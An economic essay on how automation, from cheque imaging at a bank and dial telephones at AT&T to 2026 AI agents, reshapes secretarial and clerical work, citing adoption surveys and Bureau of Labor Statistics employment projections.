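When a machine takes over part of a job, someone has to decide who does the rest. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002) describes a large American bank that made this decision twice, with the same machine and nearly opposite results. The researchers held 25 interviews over 15 months, watched about ten hours of work in each of two departments, and obtained the bank's records of pay and productivity. The workers were clerks who processed cheques, and their jobs were narrower than an assistant's.

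In 1994 the bank, which the study calls Cabot Bank, began photographing each cheque as it passed through a sorting machine. Clerks could then look at the picture on a screen instead of finding the paper. The bank also used software to read the amounts, which worked for about 57 percent of cheques by 1999.

Downstairs, the bank handled ordinary deposits. Each operator had removed the staples, keyed in the amounts, compared the total with the deposit slip and tracked down errors. Autor and colleagues suspect that the bank had kept these steps together because passing paper between people was slow. Images of the paper were very easy to share, so managers split the work the computer had not taken over into three narrow jobs.

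Upstairs, the bank handled the roughly three percent of cheques that caused trouble. One group compared signatures, another stopped payments, and a third dealt with overdrafts. A single customer's difficulties could involve all three groups, and three clerks would each search a large box for the same piece of paper. The customer might pay two fees by mistake, and the branch had no single person to call. When managers asked the clerks what annoyed them, the clerks said they wanted to divide the work by customer account, so that one person would handle all of a customer's problems. The bank agreed.

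| | Downstairs: deposits | Upstairs: problem cheques |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs before | One job covering every step | Separate jobs for each kind of problem |
| Jobs after | Three narrow jobs | One broad job, organised by customer |
| Clerks needed | 67, then 53, per million cheques | 650, then 470, per 65,000 problem cheques |
| Hourly pay in 1998 dollars | $10.03, then from $9.51 to about $13.50 | $10.64, then $13.50 |

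The bank regrouped the clerks' tasks upstairs before the cameras were ready, and to the managers' surprise, that alone cut the number of clerks needed from 650 to 530. The pictures cut it to 470, so two-thirds of the saving came from regrouping tasks. The bank could have done this years earlier, but it was busy absorbing other banks, and the prospect of the new equipment may have made the disruption seem worthwhile.

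The pay rise upstairs is smaller than it looks, because the $10.64 is an average for the lower-graded four-fifths of the clerks, while the $13.50 covers the whole department. Still, most of the clerks moved up a grade after training. Neither floor had layoffs. Upstairs, 30 percent of the staff had already been leaving each year, and downstairs, the bank's acquisitions raised the number of cheques so fast that the department grew from 67 clerks to 148. But when hiring upstairs, managers began to look for people who could see how the problems fitted together, and the new interviews favoured college graduates for work that high school graduates had nearly always done.

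Other banks bought the same equipment but kept the narrow jobs upstairs, so the equipment alone did not determine whether jobs were narrow or broad. Assistants had already held both kinds, narrow jobs in typing pools and broad ones coordinating teams.

Banks could also send the images to keyers elsewhere. Autor and colleagues mention that another bank, Sun Trust, had begun sending images from many sites to an especially efficient group of keyers near Atlanta, and point out that it could as easily have sent them abroad.

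### Why a dearer worker can look like a saving

Highly paid people did clerical work before they had computers. Schirvar recounts that around 1960 the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider timed his own working day and found that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think.

In 1980 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, published *Better Use Can Be Made Of Federal Professional Staff*. It had sent questionnaires to 2,942 federal professionals, including engineers, lawyers, physicians and military officers, and 2,475 replied. About 57 percent said they spent at least a tenth of their time on work they should have been able to delegate. The auditors treated a tenth of each person's time on such work as unavoidable and calculated that the excess in four agencies equaled the work of 8,274 full-time professionals. Lower-graded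 staff cost $21,900 a year less per person, so by that calculation the agencies were wasting about $181 million a year.

The auditors did not verify the time estimates, and people may be quick to say that someone else should do the dull parts of their job. Two-thirds of the professionals blamed limits on the number of employees for their having to do clerical work. Under such a limit, an agency that hires a clerk has one less position for a professional, however little the clerk costs. It will tend to hire the professional, who then does the clerk's work.

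A company with no limit on staff can make a similar mistake. In an invented example, ten managers share one assistant, who costs $30 an hour for 1,800 hours a year, or $54,000. Each manager costs $90 an hour. The company buys software that halves the assistant's work, then abolishes the post. The managers take on the remaining 900 hours, about two hours a week each.

The budget shows a saving of $54,000, less the price of the software. But 900 hours of managers' time are worth $81,000, so the company is at least $27,000 worse off. The accounts don't show this loss, because managers get the same salary whether they work on strategy or book hotels. Instead, reports are late and managers work longer evenings. At these wages, the change saves money only if the managers can do the work in less than a third of the time it took the assistant.

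From 1985, Peter Sassone, an economist at Georgia Tech, carried out 20 case studies in departments of five large American corporations, at first to measure the benefits of their new computers. He recorded how much work people did and how much skill it required. The writer Cal Newport summarises the results, which Sassone published in 1992, in *On the Law of Diminishing Specialization*. The computers had allowed managers and professionals to do tasks that once needed support staff, and companies had cut the support staff. Senior people in one marketing department spent more than a day a week making charts for presentations. Corporate bankers elsewhere spent over a quarter of their time on routine dealings with clients.

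Sassone compared a typical department with one whose professionals spent more of their time on professional work. He concluded that the typical department could save over 15 percent of its payroll, about $7,400 per employee per year, by employing more support staff and fewer managers and professionals.

The direction of this result is believable, but a company would struggle to realize the full gain. In the invented example, the managers' 900 hours equal half of one manager's working year, spread over ten people at two hours a week each. The company cannot cut a position to recover that time, so it gains only if the ten managers use it for something valuable. Employers also kept cutting assistants for decades after Sassone's study, and some must have noticed how their managers were spending their time. Software kept improving too, and tasks that wasted a banker's time in 1988 may have taken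 a few minutes by 2005.

For some tasks, self-service saved money from the start. In the hypothetical office where a letter takes the assistant 30 minutes, the manager also spends 10 minutes dictating it and perhaps 3 reading and signing it. A manager who types the letter in 15 minutes spends 2 more minutes and saves the assistant 30. At the wages above, that costs $3 and saves $15. Delegation is worth most for tasks that take much longer to do than to explain, such as a chart that a manager can explain in five minutes but that takes two hours to draw.

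Companies mostly put a computer on every desk instead of sorting tasks this way, and managers took over preparing charts as well as letters.

### Eight tasks over fifty years

The table follows eight tasks for an ordinary middle manager. Top executives kept an assistant for most of them throughout.

| Task | Who did it in 1975 | Who did it in 2015 | What an AI agent does with it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
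| Typing letters and reports | Assistant or typing pool | Manager | Drafts the text from a short instruction |
| Copying and filing | Assistant | Software | Searches the files and summarises what it finds |
| Mail and telephone messages | Assistant | Manager, with voicemail and email | Sorts messages and drafts replies |
| Arranging meetings | Assistant, with a paper diary | Manager, with a shared calendar | Compares calendars, proposes times and sends invitations |
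| Booking travel | Assistant, often through a travel agent | Manager, on a website | Finds and books a trip, usually after someone approves the cost |
| Expense claims | Assistant | Manager | Reads the receipts and fills in the form |
| Minutes of meetings | Assistant, in shorthand | Manager, as a few bullet points, or nobody | Transcribes the meeting and lists the decisions |
| Visitors, favours and awkward colleagues | Assistant | Manager, or an assistant shared by a team | Supplies background notes |

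The last column assumes that someone has given the agent access to the mailbox, the calendar and a means of payment. In tests, agents still fail at some of these tasks.

Assistants now use some of this software themselves. In *The CEO who vowed to ‘fire anyone who doesn’t use AI’*, Claire Savage (2026) reported for the Associated Press in July that Deanna Danger, executive assistant to the chief information officer at Vanderbilt University, no longer takes notes in meetings because Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT do it for her. Danger now takes part in the discussion, and says that work that used to take hours now takes under five minutes. Other assistants at an online gathering she runs used AI to make flyers, find restaurants for executive events, write captions for social media and draft descriptions of office procedures.

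These tasks are mostly writing and looking things up. The reporting includes little about agents that book trips or run calendars without supervision. It also describes the keenest users, since Danger's gathering attracts people who want to talk about their work and another of Savage's sources sells AI training to assistants. A coach of executive assistants told Savage that many would like to use AI but have no time to learn it, and that some bosses still want them only to bring the coffee.

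Assistants who are keen on AI use it to take notes, and they keep their jobs and take on new tasks. Stephanie Martinez, assistant to the head of the webinar company Sequel.io, handles most of the firm's invoices and billing. When the company wanted more customer reviews, she used AI to search all its customer correspondence for the likeliest reviewers and draft messages to them. Nobody would have asked a secretary to do this in 1975, because reading all the correspondence would have taken too long.

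### The work that managers absorbed

In the third column of the table, the manager does most of the work. If agents are good at typing, sorting mail, booking and filing claims, then people other than assistants do most of the work that agents could take over. In a hypothetical company with 200 office workers, four of them assistants, if each of the other 196 spent two hours a week on their own bookings, claims and scheduling, that would total 392 hours a week, compared with the 160 hours that the four assistants work together.

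Agents seem likely to take over the managers' share of clerical work first, because an hour of a manager's time costs more than an hour of an assistant's. A manager can also hand an expense claim to an agent without anyone's permission, and nobody loses a job as a result. An office could therefore automate a great deal of clerical work without changing the number of assistants.

Company budgets push in the opposite direction. The accounts never showed the cost of giving managers clerical work, and they will not show the gain from relieving them of it. They do not record two hours a week of each of 196 people's time, but they do list an assistant's salary, which someone can cut. A company that buys agents to make its staff more productive may keep its assistants, but one that buys them to reduce this year's costs will probably cut assistants first, as executives did with personal computers,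 even if the larger gain lies elsewhere.

Manthorpe describes the old secretary as the manager's interface with the office. The manager spoke to one person, who handled the typewriter, the filing cabinet, the diary and the telephone. Computers split this role into separate tasks and gave the manager a program for each. Manthorpe suggests that AI may combine those tasks again, so that the manager would once more say what is wanted and leave the rest to a person or a machine.

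The tasks involved in a business trip are easier to handle together. The traveller looks up the dates in one program, types them into a second to book the flight and a third to book the hotel, tells colleagues in a fourth, and enters the receipts in a fifth. If the meeting moves by a day, all of it has to change. An assistant kept track of the dates across these tasks, and an agent with access to all five programs can do the same. The gain could be large, judging by the upper floor of Cabot Bank, where having one clerk handle everything for a customer saved more labour than the new machine did.

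The old role involved more than errands, however. Oana Manolache, the head of Sequel.io, supports AI strongly enough to have once written that she would fire anyone who didn't use it. Yet she told Savage that AI might replace the "traditional" assistant but could not replace Martinez, whose work consists largely of making judgement calls and knowing how the executives stand with the people they deal with. Manolache has an obvious reason to praise her own assistant in public. Still, the work she thinks AI cannot replace matches the last row of the table, where software has made the least difference in fifty years.

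Manthorpe expects that computers, which made everyone an accidental secretary, will now make everyone an accidental manager of software, and that many people will find this a chore. As before, an agent will save them time only if explaining a task is quicker than doing it. A good assistant needed little explanation after ten years with the same boss. An agent that keeps a record of its user's habits could need almost as little for flights and meeting times, but it would need access to nearly everything the user reads and writes. Assistants at Danger's gathering were already worried about data security.

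If agents do bring the secretary's old tasks back together, employers will have to decide, as the bank did, whether to make what is left of the assistant's job bigger or smaller. Even a bigger job could move abroad. Martinez, for example, works from El Salvador through a firm that trains Latin American assistants and places them mainly with American technology companies.

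## Why offices were slow to adopt automation

In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a switch that connected telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which ran most American telephones, did not install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced its last local operators on 4 June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) try to explain why this took almost ninety years in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. AT&T had money, capable managers and its own equipment factory, so a lack of resources does not explain the delay.

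By the 1920s AT&T employed more people than any other American company, and over half of them were telephone operators. An operator's basic task was very narrow, plugging a wire into a switchboard to join two lines.

### The work around the switchboard

A caller in a large city spoke first to an "A" operator, who took the request, monitored and timed the call, and wrote the billing ticket. She usually passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other person. At busy times an A operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000. Other operators looked up numbers, connected long-distance calls, or helped callers with wrong numbers and faulty lines.

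AT&T had designed its telephones, directories, prices and accounts around human operators. The manual system also worked well. When the company tried automatic equipment in the early 1900s, its engineers found that it "did not permit any material savings or better service than manual". It took them more than another decade to get the equipment to match the operators' speed and error rate. In 1917 AT&T began advising its regional companies to install the machines in big cities, where it expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators.

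To switch to dial telephones, AT&T also had to change the rest of its business. Callers used to ask for an exchange by name and then give a four-digit number, but a dial had only digits. AT&T printed letters next to the digits so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. It also issued new handsets and directories, rewired its exchanges or moved them into new buildings, and found other ways to time calls and provide emergency and information services. It used newspapers, radio, cinemas and live demonstrations to teach the public to dial. Some customers resented having to do the operator's work, and some businesses may have hired secretaries to place their calls. Regulators had to approve any change in prices, and Congress held hearings about the lost jobs.

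Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the main obstacle to automation was how much the rest of AT&T depended on the way calls were connected. They reject the simpler explanation that AT&T could not separate the operators' several duties, because the company handed call monitoring and billing to other workers without great difficulty once the machines arrived.

They looked for signs of this wider change by reading more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find when each city changed to dial service. They then used the censuses of 1910 to 1940 to compare telephone workers in cities that had changed with those in cities that had not. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the change cut the number of operators by more than a third. It also raised the number of female clerks by roughly 10 percent and electrical engineers by 14 percent, and reduced the number of electricians by about 10 percent. Most of these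 cities had very few clerks or engineers in the telephone industry, so the percentages describe small numbers of people, but they suggest that the companies reorganised other work as well.

### When one machine makes things worse

Feigenbaum and Gross also offer a simple model of the problem, in which a company carries out *n* activities, such as billing and long-distance service. Each activity consists of its own task and a task that all the activities share, in this case connecting calls. Automating either task cuts the activity's cost by α/2. The company saves a further β if people do both tasks or machines do both, because the tasks then fit together better. Each machine has the same fixed price. The numbers in the third column are invented.

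| What the company automates | Cost of each activity | If α = 0.3 and β = 0.2 | Machines to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − β | 0.80 | 0 |
| The shared task only | 1 − α/2 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Everything | 1 − α − β | 0.50 | *n* + 1 |

In the invented case, automating only the shared task raises costs whenever β is larger than α/2, even if the machine is free. Automating everything cuts costs a lot but requires many investments at once, so the company may reasonably do nothing for years. Once the machines improve or the market grows, the company makes all the changes together.

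The model describes an extreme case in which one task enters every activity. Feigenbaum and Gross do not estimate β for AT&T, so the model shows how a long delay could be rational but does not measure how much of the actual delay came from this cause.

### Why small towns waited

AT&T knew how to install dial service by the early 1920s, yet only 32 percent of its telephones had it by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The Depression and wartime copper shortages interrupted the work, but these interruptions were too short to explain why it continued into the 1970s.

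Most of the remaining delay came from differences in town size. A network of N telephones has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, so 1,000 telephones have about half a million and 45,000 have more than a billion. In a large city, operators needed more switchboards, had more exchange names to learn and passed more calls to one another, so the cost of each call rose as the city grew. Automatic switching was valuable mainly because it slowed this rise. In a small town, an operator could reach every line, so automatic switching saved little.

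The order in which cities switched to dial service fits this explanation. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities had at least some dial service, compared with 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest. Cities where more young women already had jobs did not switch earlier, although AT&T's managers had complained of a shortage of operators.

Some of Strowger's first customers, however, were small independent telephone companies in rural areas, which found it hard to staff a switchboard all night. The machine let them offer night service that callers had been doing without, so it could be worth buying even in a tiny market.

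AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, so it may have felt little pressure to cut costs. But Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulators let AT&T justify higher prices by its investment in equipment, which if anything gave it a reason to buy machines. The switch from manual to automatic exchanges took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. State postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so these cases cannot show whether competition would have sped up automation.

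### Connected tasks in an office

A narrow task is generally hard to automate when many other tasks depend on it, however simple the task is. Farmers adopted hybrid seed corn quickly where it suited local conditions, because they could plant it without changing much else. By contrast, when the US Internal Revenue Service began processing tax returns by computer in the 1960s, it needed a new system of taxpayer numbers, moved work from local branches to central offices and had to review its whole organisation. In an MIT Sloan article, the researcher Kristina McElheran warns that things "start to come unglued" if one part of a system changes and the rest does not keep up. She adds that inertia and the cost of adjusting also slowed the adoption of word processors.

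An assistant's tasks differ a great deal in how much they depend on other people's work. Photocopying is almost independent, because nobody who receives a copy has to change how they work. Scheduling is much more interdependent, like connecting calls.

Suppose someone asks to meet a finance director for an hour next week, and her calendar is free on Thursday at three. Her assistant knows that she keeps that hour to prepare for Friday's board meeting, and that the chief executive may have it but a supplier may not. He also knows that two of the people invited are on bad terms, and that the organiser of Wednesday's review will gladly move it if someone phones first. He has probably written down very little of what he knows about the director's priorities, the decisions she lets him make, and how people get on. A mistake in the booking carries over to the flights and expense claims that follow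 from it.

Shared calendars worked when whole offices changed their habits. Staff had to enter all their appointments, block out time they wanted to protect and accept that colleagues could book the rest. If half the staff kept paper diaries, the software would show free hours that were not free. AT&T's customers also had to change their habits when they learned to dial, but AT&T could set a date for a whole town to switch, whereas senior managers in an office were hard to compel. Executive assistants may have kept their scheduling work partly for this reason and partly because they knew the most unwritten rules.

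By this rule, AI agents should take over transcription, document searches and receipts before managing an executive's diary. Under the rule, interconnected tasks are automated later, but they can still be automated. AT&T automated connecting calls, its most interconnected task, because doing it by hand was becoming too expensive.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025 (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). Those figures probably missed much of the use of AI for the kind of work assistants do. The original question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services" and not simple tasks such as drafting emails (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*,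 2026).

In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function. The share reporting it was 17.3 percent then and 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Later that October, an executive order required the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question, which makes newer figures slightly harder to compare with earlier ones. The share for the two weeks to 1 November was 25 percent.

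Large firms are ahead of small ones in adopting AI, as large cities were with dial telephones, but the differences are smaller. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six surveys up to October 2026 and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3 percent of firms with one to four employees. Firms with five to nine employees had a slightly lower rate than those with one to four.

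Other surveys give much higher figures, mostly because their questions and respondents differ. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several of them, including an index based on payments by customers of Ramp, a financial software company. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms by their number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) includes a survey of workers, and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries.

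| Source | Who | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | US firms with employees, October 2026 | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 25% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | The same survey weighted by employees, winter 2025–26 | As above | 32% |
| Allen | US workers, November 2025 | Generative AI used for work | About 41% |
| Benaich, from Ramp data | Ramp's US business customers, September 2026 | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
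| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia | Active use of AI | 69% |

The Census figure is the best guide to how many US firms use AI, and the employee-weighted figure is the best guide to how many people work for those firms. Neither measures how much work AI does. In the Census working paper, 57 percent of the firms using AI used it in no more than three business functions, and 66 percent used it only to help people with tasks, without handing any over completely. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years.

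Use of AI agents is growing mainly in large organisations. In a global survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 40 percent of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 percent. A firm scaling up agents may be using them to write software rather than manage calendars, and about two in ten respondents said they were scaling up agents for coding.

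Existing users are also moving to stronger models. Between April and November 2026, the average ChatGPT business user's weekly requests to OpenAI's most capable models rose 3.5 times, while total requests rose 1.4 times, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Engineering and IT staff used the most capable models more than administrative staff.

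### What AI could do and what people use it for

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study in March 2026 comparing theoretical and observed AI exposure. It measured theoretical exposure using scores that other researchers had given to individual tasks in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would require extra software, and 0 otherwise.

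For the observed measure, Anthropic counts a task only if Claude's users do it often enough at work. The task gets full weight if users have automated it and half weight if Claude helps a person do it. Anthropic then averages these weights across the job, according to the time each task takes. The example below uses invented numbers to apply both measures to an assistant.

| Task | Share of working time | Theoretical score | Observed weight |
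|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 30% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Scheduling | 30% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Entering invoices | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Receiving visitors | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| **Whole job** | **100%** | **65%** | **35%** |

In Anthropic's study, theoretical exposure is 90 percent for office and administrative support and 94 percent for computing and mathematical jobs. Observed exposure in computing is 33 percent in that study and 35.8 percent in *How AI will reshape work* (Yanatma, 2026), so it is safest to say about a third. *How AI will reshape work* reports 34.3 percent for office and administrative support. Some office jobs have much higher observed exposure, such as data entry keyers at 67 percent.

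Slow adoption explains only part of the gap between theoretical exposure, at 90 percent, and observed exposure, at a third. AI can double the speed of a task without replacing the person who does it, so even full adoption might not raise observed exposure to the theoretical figure. Anthropic also sees only the use of its own models, so it misses work done with competitors' products. The 2023 scores are out of date, and new ones would probably be higher for tasks that need several programs.

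Anthropic suggests that some feasible tasks are also missing from its data because of legal limits, the need for particular software and the need for people to check the results. For example, authorising prescription refills scores 1 in theory, but Anthropic has not seen Claude do it. The scores also don't account for how tasks depend on one another, and that dependence delayed the dial. A similar calculation for AT&T's operators in 1917 would have given a theoretical exposure of 70 to 80 percent and an observed exposure of zero. In 1940, 40 percent of the company's telephones still depended on an operator for local calls.

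### Adoption and job advertisements

*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) finds that industries that used more AI did not advertise fewer jobs. A drop in advertisements might be expected if firms were already using AI to replace many workers. The paper compares online job advertisements from September 2023 to November 2025 with the share of firms using AI in each of 72 industries, allowing for delays of one to twelve months. Most estimates of the relationship are slightly positive, and only one is statistically significant.

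Liu and Webber also look at more than a million individual firms, counting a firm as an adopter if it has previously advertised for AI skills. The sample is large enough to detect even tiny effects. If the relationship were entirely causal, which they do not claim, AI would have raised the number of job advertisements in 2025 by between 0.04 and 0.13 percent, which is practically zero.

This is good evidence that AI did not cause the general slowdown in hiring up to late 2025, but weak evidence about assistants, because Liu and Webber count all of a firm's advertisements together. A firm that stops advertising for two assistants and advertises for two engineers instead looks unchanged in their count. They acknowledge this, and say that more hiring in some occupations must so far have balanced any large losses in others.

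Such losses may already have begun. The Dallas Fed's *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (September 2026) reported that generative AI had reduced demand in Texas for occupations whose tasks it can automate. Two-thirds of the Texas firms the Dallas Fed surveyed in May used AI, up from 40 percent two years earlier.

### Old obstacles and new ones

An office that starts using an AI agent does not need most of what AT&T had to build. The agent runs on the supplier's computers and uses the programs the office already has. Nobody needs a new telephone number, and the person receiving an invitation does not need an agent. A firm with three employees can buy the same agent as a bank, because the supplier has already paid to develop it. This probably helps explain why the smallest firms are not far behind in the Census figures.

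In the model, β is smaller when agents use the same programs as people. An agent can put a meeting in a calendar that an assistant also uses, and either can correct the other's entries. Firms can therefore automate one task at a time, which AT&T mostly could not do.

Access rights are a harder problem, because an agent needs much the same access as an assistant. Firms have long trusted assistants to read a manager's mail, write in her name and spend the firm's money, but unlike an agent, an assistant can be interviewed, embarrassed or dismissed. When YouGov asked small British businesses about the main barriers to using AI, 51 percent named data security and privacy, and 33 percent named legal and compliance issues.

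Agents also need information that many firms do not have in usable form. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, cites surveys in which managers blamed slow adoption on scattered, poor-quality data and computer systems that do not connect. The Next Web, reporting on official British statistics, concluded that a lack of internal data held firms back more than fear did. In the finance director's case, the most important information was in the assistant's head. A firm could ask him to write it down, but most people would not want some of it on file, such as who is not speaking to whom.

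Reliability was the most common worry in YouGov's survey, at 65 percent. Small error rates add up over several steps. If an agent gets each of five steps in booking a trip right 98 percent of the time, and nobody catches its mistakes, about one trip in ten will go wrong. At 99.8 percent, it would be about one in a hundred. AT&T waited to automate until its machines were about as accurate as its operators. An office can start using agents earlier if someone checks each booking, but the checking takes up some of the time saved.

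The slowest change is likely to be in how firms divide up the work, as it was for the bank that photographed its cheques. The Census working paper gives early evidence of how this affects jobs. Only 2 percent of firms said that AI had reduced their employment, and these cuts were more common in firms that used AI in many business functions and had invested in changing their operations. Among firms similar in both respects, those whose workers used AI for more of their own tasks were no more likely to have cut jobs. Reorganisation may not cause the cuts, since a firm that already plans to shrink may reorganise for that reason. But if it does, assistants whose colleagues all use AI may see little change in their jobs until their employer reorganises the office.

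## How fast assistant jobs have declined, and the official projections

The number of secretaries in the United States fell by about 2.5 percent a year between 2004 and 2024. At that rate, the number of jobs halves in about 27 years, well within one working life, though the drop in any single year is small.

### Annual rates since 2004

The compound annual rate, (end/start)^(1/years) − 1, is the steady yearly change that would turn the first number into the last. Dividing a total decline by the number of years understates the yearly rate because each year's loss comes out of a smaller workforce. The number of secretaries fell 40 percent over 20 years, or 2.5 percent a year rather than 2.

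The press figures of 3.5 million secretaries in 2004 and 2.1 million twenty years later are comparable, even though the official categories changed in between. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, which gives household survey results for 2004, lists all secretaries in one category of 3,522,000 people. The bureau's 2024 results split them into four categories: 1,758,000 general, 234,000 executive, 85,000 medical and 43,000 legal secretaries, for a total of 2,120,000. Comparing the 2004 total with only the general secretaries in 2024 would overstate the decline, suggesting a fall of 3.4 percent a year.

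| Occupation | Employed, 2004 | Employed, 2024 | Annual change | Years to halve at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word processors and typists | 319,000 | 43,000 | −9.5% | 7 |
| Telephone operators | 56,000 | 16,000 | −6.1% | 11 |
| Data entry keyers | 504,000 | 226,000 | −3.9% | 17 |
| Bank tellers | 424,000 | 231,000 | −3.0% | 23 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 3,522,000 | 2,120,000 | −2.5% | 27 |
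| Bookkeeping clerks | 1,567,000 | 1,197,000 | −1.3% | 51 |

Total employment grew by 0.7 percent a year over the same period, so secretaries fell from 2.5 percent of employed people to 1.3 percent. Jobs that consisted mostly of one task shrank fastest, and secretaries, whose work mixes tasks, are near the bottom of the table. The fall has also been much slower than the rise between 1900 and 1940, when the combined number of typists, stenographers and secretaries grew by 6.2 percent a year, by Rashid's census counts.

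The rates for typists and operators are rough, because a national survey includes very few people in such small occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date* and the tables published with it give 2025 estimates of 62,000 typists and 26,000 operators. The increase in typists that year is unlikely to reflect real hiring, but ending the calculation in 2025 would change the typists' rate to −7.5 percent and the operators' to −3.6 percent.

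### Two forecasts from the 1980s

In the mid-1980s the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin used an industry-by-industry model of the American economy to estimate how computers would change each kind of work by 2000. If firms adopted computers quickly, they expected clerical workers to fall from about 18 percent of employment in 1978 to about 11 percent.

That fall did happen, but later. Office and administrative support workers made up 14 percent of employed people in 2004, or 13 percent without the stock clerks and order fillers whom statisticians have since moved to another group. By 2024 the share was 9.8 percent. If it fell by the same amount each year, it passed 11 percent in about 2016. Leontief and Duchin's clerical group does not match today's exactly, so the date could be off by a few years, but they were early by about a decade and a half. They had a fairly good idea of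 what the machines could eventually do, but offices took much longer to reorganise around them than the fast scenario allowed.

The 1986 National Academies report made the opposite mistake by predicting that varied work would protect secretaries as it protected nurses. Between 2004 and 2025, the number of secretaries fell by almost half, while the number of healthcare practitioners and technicians, a group that includes nurses, grew from 6.7 million to 10.4 million. Managers could do much of a secretary's work themselves, but patients can do little of a nurse's work, and there are more patients every year.

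### The projections for 2025 to 2035

Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment ten years ahead. In August 2026 it projected that the US economy would add 5.9 million jobs by 2035 and that office and administrative support would lose 752,100, the largest loss among the 22 major occupational groups. Of the 30 occupations with the largest projected losses, 14 are in this group. The last column of the table repeats the rates from the household survey.

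| Occupation | Jobs, 2025 | Projected jobs, 2035 | Change over the decade | Projected annual rate | Annual rate, 2004–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word processors and typists | 40,400 | 26,500 | −34.4% | −4.1% | −9.5% |
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | 98,200 | −25.5% | −2.9% | −3.9% |
| Bank tellers | 339,200 | 294,500 | −13.2% | −1.4% | −3.0% |
| General secretaries | 1,889,800 | 1,775,700 | −6.0% | −0.6% | −2.5% (all secretaries) |
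| Bookkeeping clerks | 1,532,400 | 1,446,800 | −5.6% | −0.6% | −1.3% |
| All office and administrative support | About 18.8 million | About 18 million | −4.0% | −0.4% | −0.7% (without stock clerks) |

In every row, the Bureau projects a slower decline than the most recent one. Part of the difference comes from measurement, since the projections rely mainly on the employer survey and the past rates on the household survey. Even so, it is odd that the Bureau projects the slowest decline in decades for the first full decade of generative AI.

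The outlook for general secretaries worsened sharply in a year. In the 2024–34 edition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected they would lose 30,800 jobs, about 2 percent. In the new edition, the projected loss is 114,100. The projection for the whole group stayed at −4 percent. In 2024–34 the Bureau also expected executive secretaries to lose 2 percent of their jobs and legal secretaries 6 percent, while medical secretaries gained 4 percent, so the projected total for all four hardly changed. None of these three categories is among the 30 largest projected losses in the new edition, the smallest of which is 13,200 jobs.

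The Bureau's count of general secretaries' jobs also fell, from 1,944,000 in 2024 to 1,889,800 in 2025. The 2025 figure is already below the 1,913,200 that the Bureau had projected for 2034. Revised estimates or new job titles may account for some of the drop, but the ten-year projection probably understated the decline.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections are cautious largely because of its method. It first projects the labour force and the size of the economy, then projects employment in each industry, and then divides each industry's jobs among occupations. It changes an occupation's share of an industry only where it has a specific reason. In the 2024–34 edition, for example, it cut the share of insurance claims adjusters in every industry because it expected software and AI to automate much of their work. For secretaries, it cites staff who now prepare their own documents and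 executive assistants who support several managers.

The Bureau assumes that technology will advance as it has in the past and that the economy will be at full employment in the final year of the projection. Under these assumptions, if AI made every industry more productive by the same amount, the Bureau's model would show higher output and the same number of secretaries. AI could change the projected number only by raising productivity more in some industries than in others, or by changing the mix of occupations within them. The Bureau says it has no data to estimate the differences between industries, and calls adjusting for them "highly speculative". It changes the occupational mix only on convincing evidence of a long-term shift, and such evidence tends to appear after the shift has begun.

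The Bureau therefore describes the projections as a scenario rather than a forecast, and advises readers to pay more attention to the direction and relative size of the changes than to the exact numbers. Read that way, the table's ranking is useful, and the −6 percent for general secretaries is at the mild end of the plausible range. It is the decline to expect if AI changes offices over the decade roughly as much as earlier software did.

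### How the Bureau scores exposure to AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps most of its evidence on AI in a separate product, the AI exposure categories, which it published on the same day. The categories combine five existing measures for 831 occupations. Three are theoretical, with one based on whether AI applications are relevant to the abilities a job requires and two on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The other two are based on observed use of AI.

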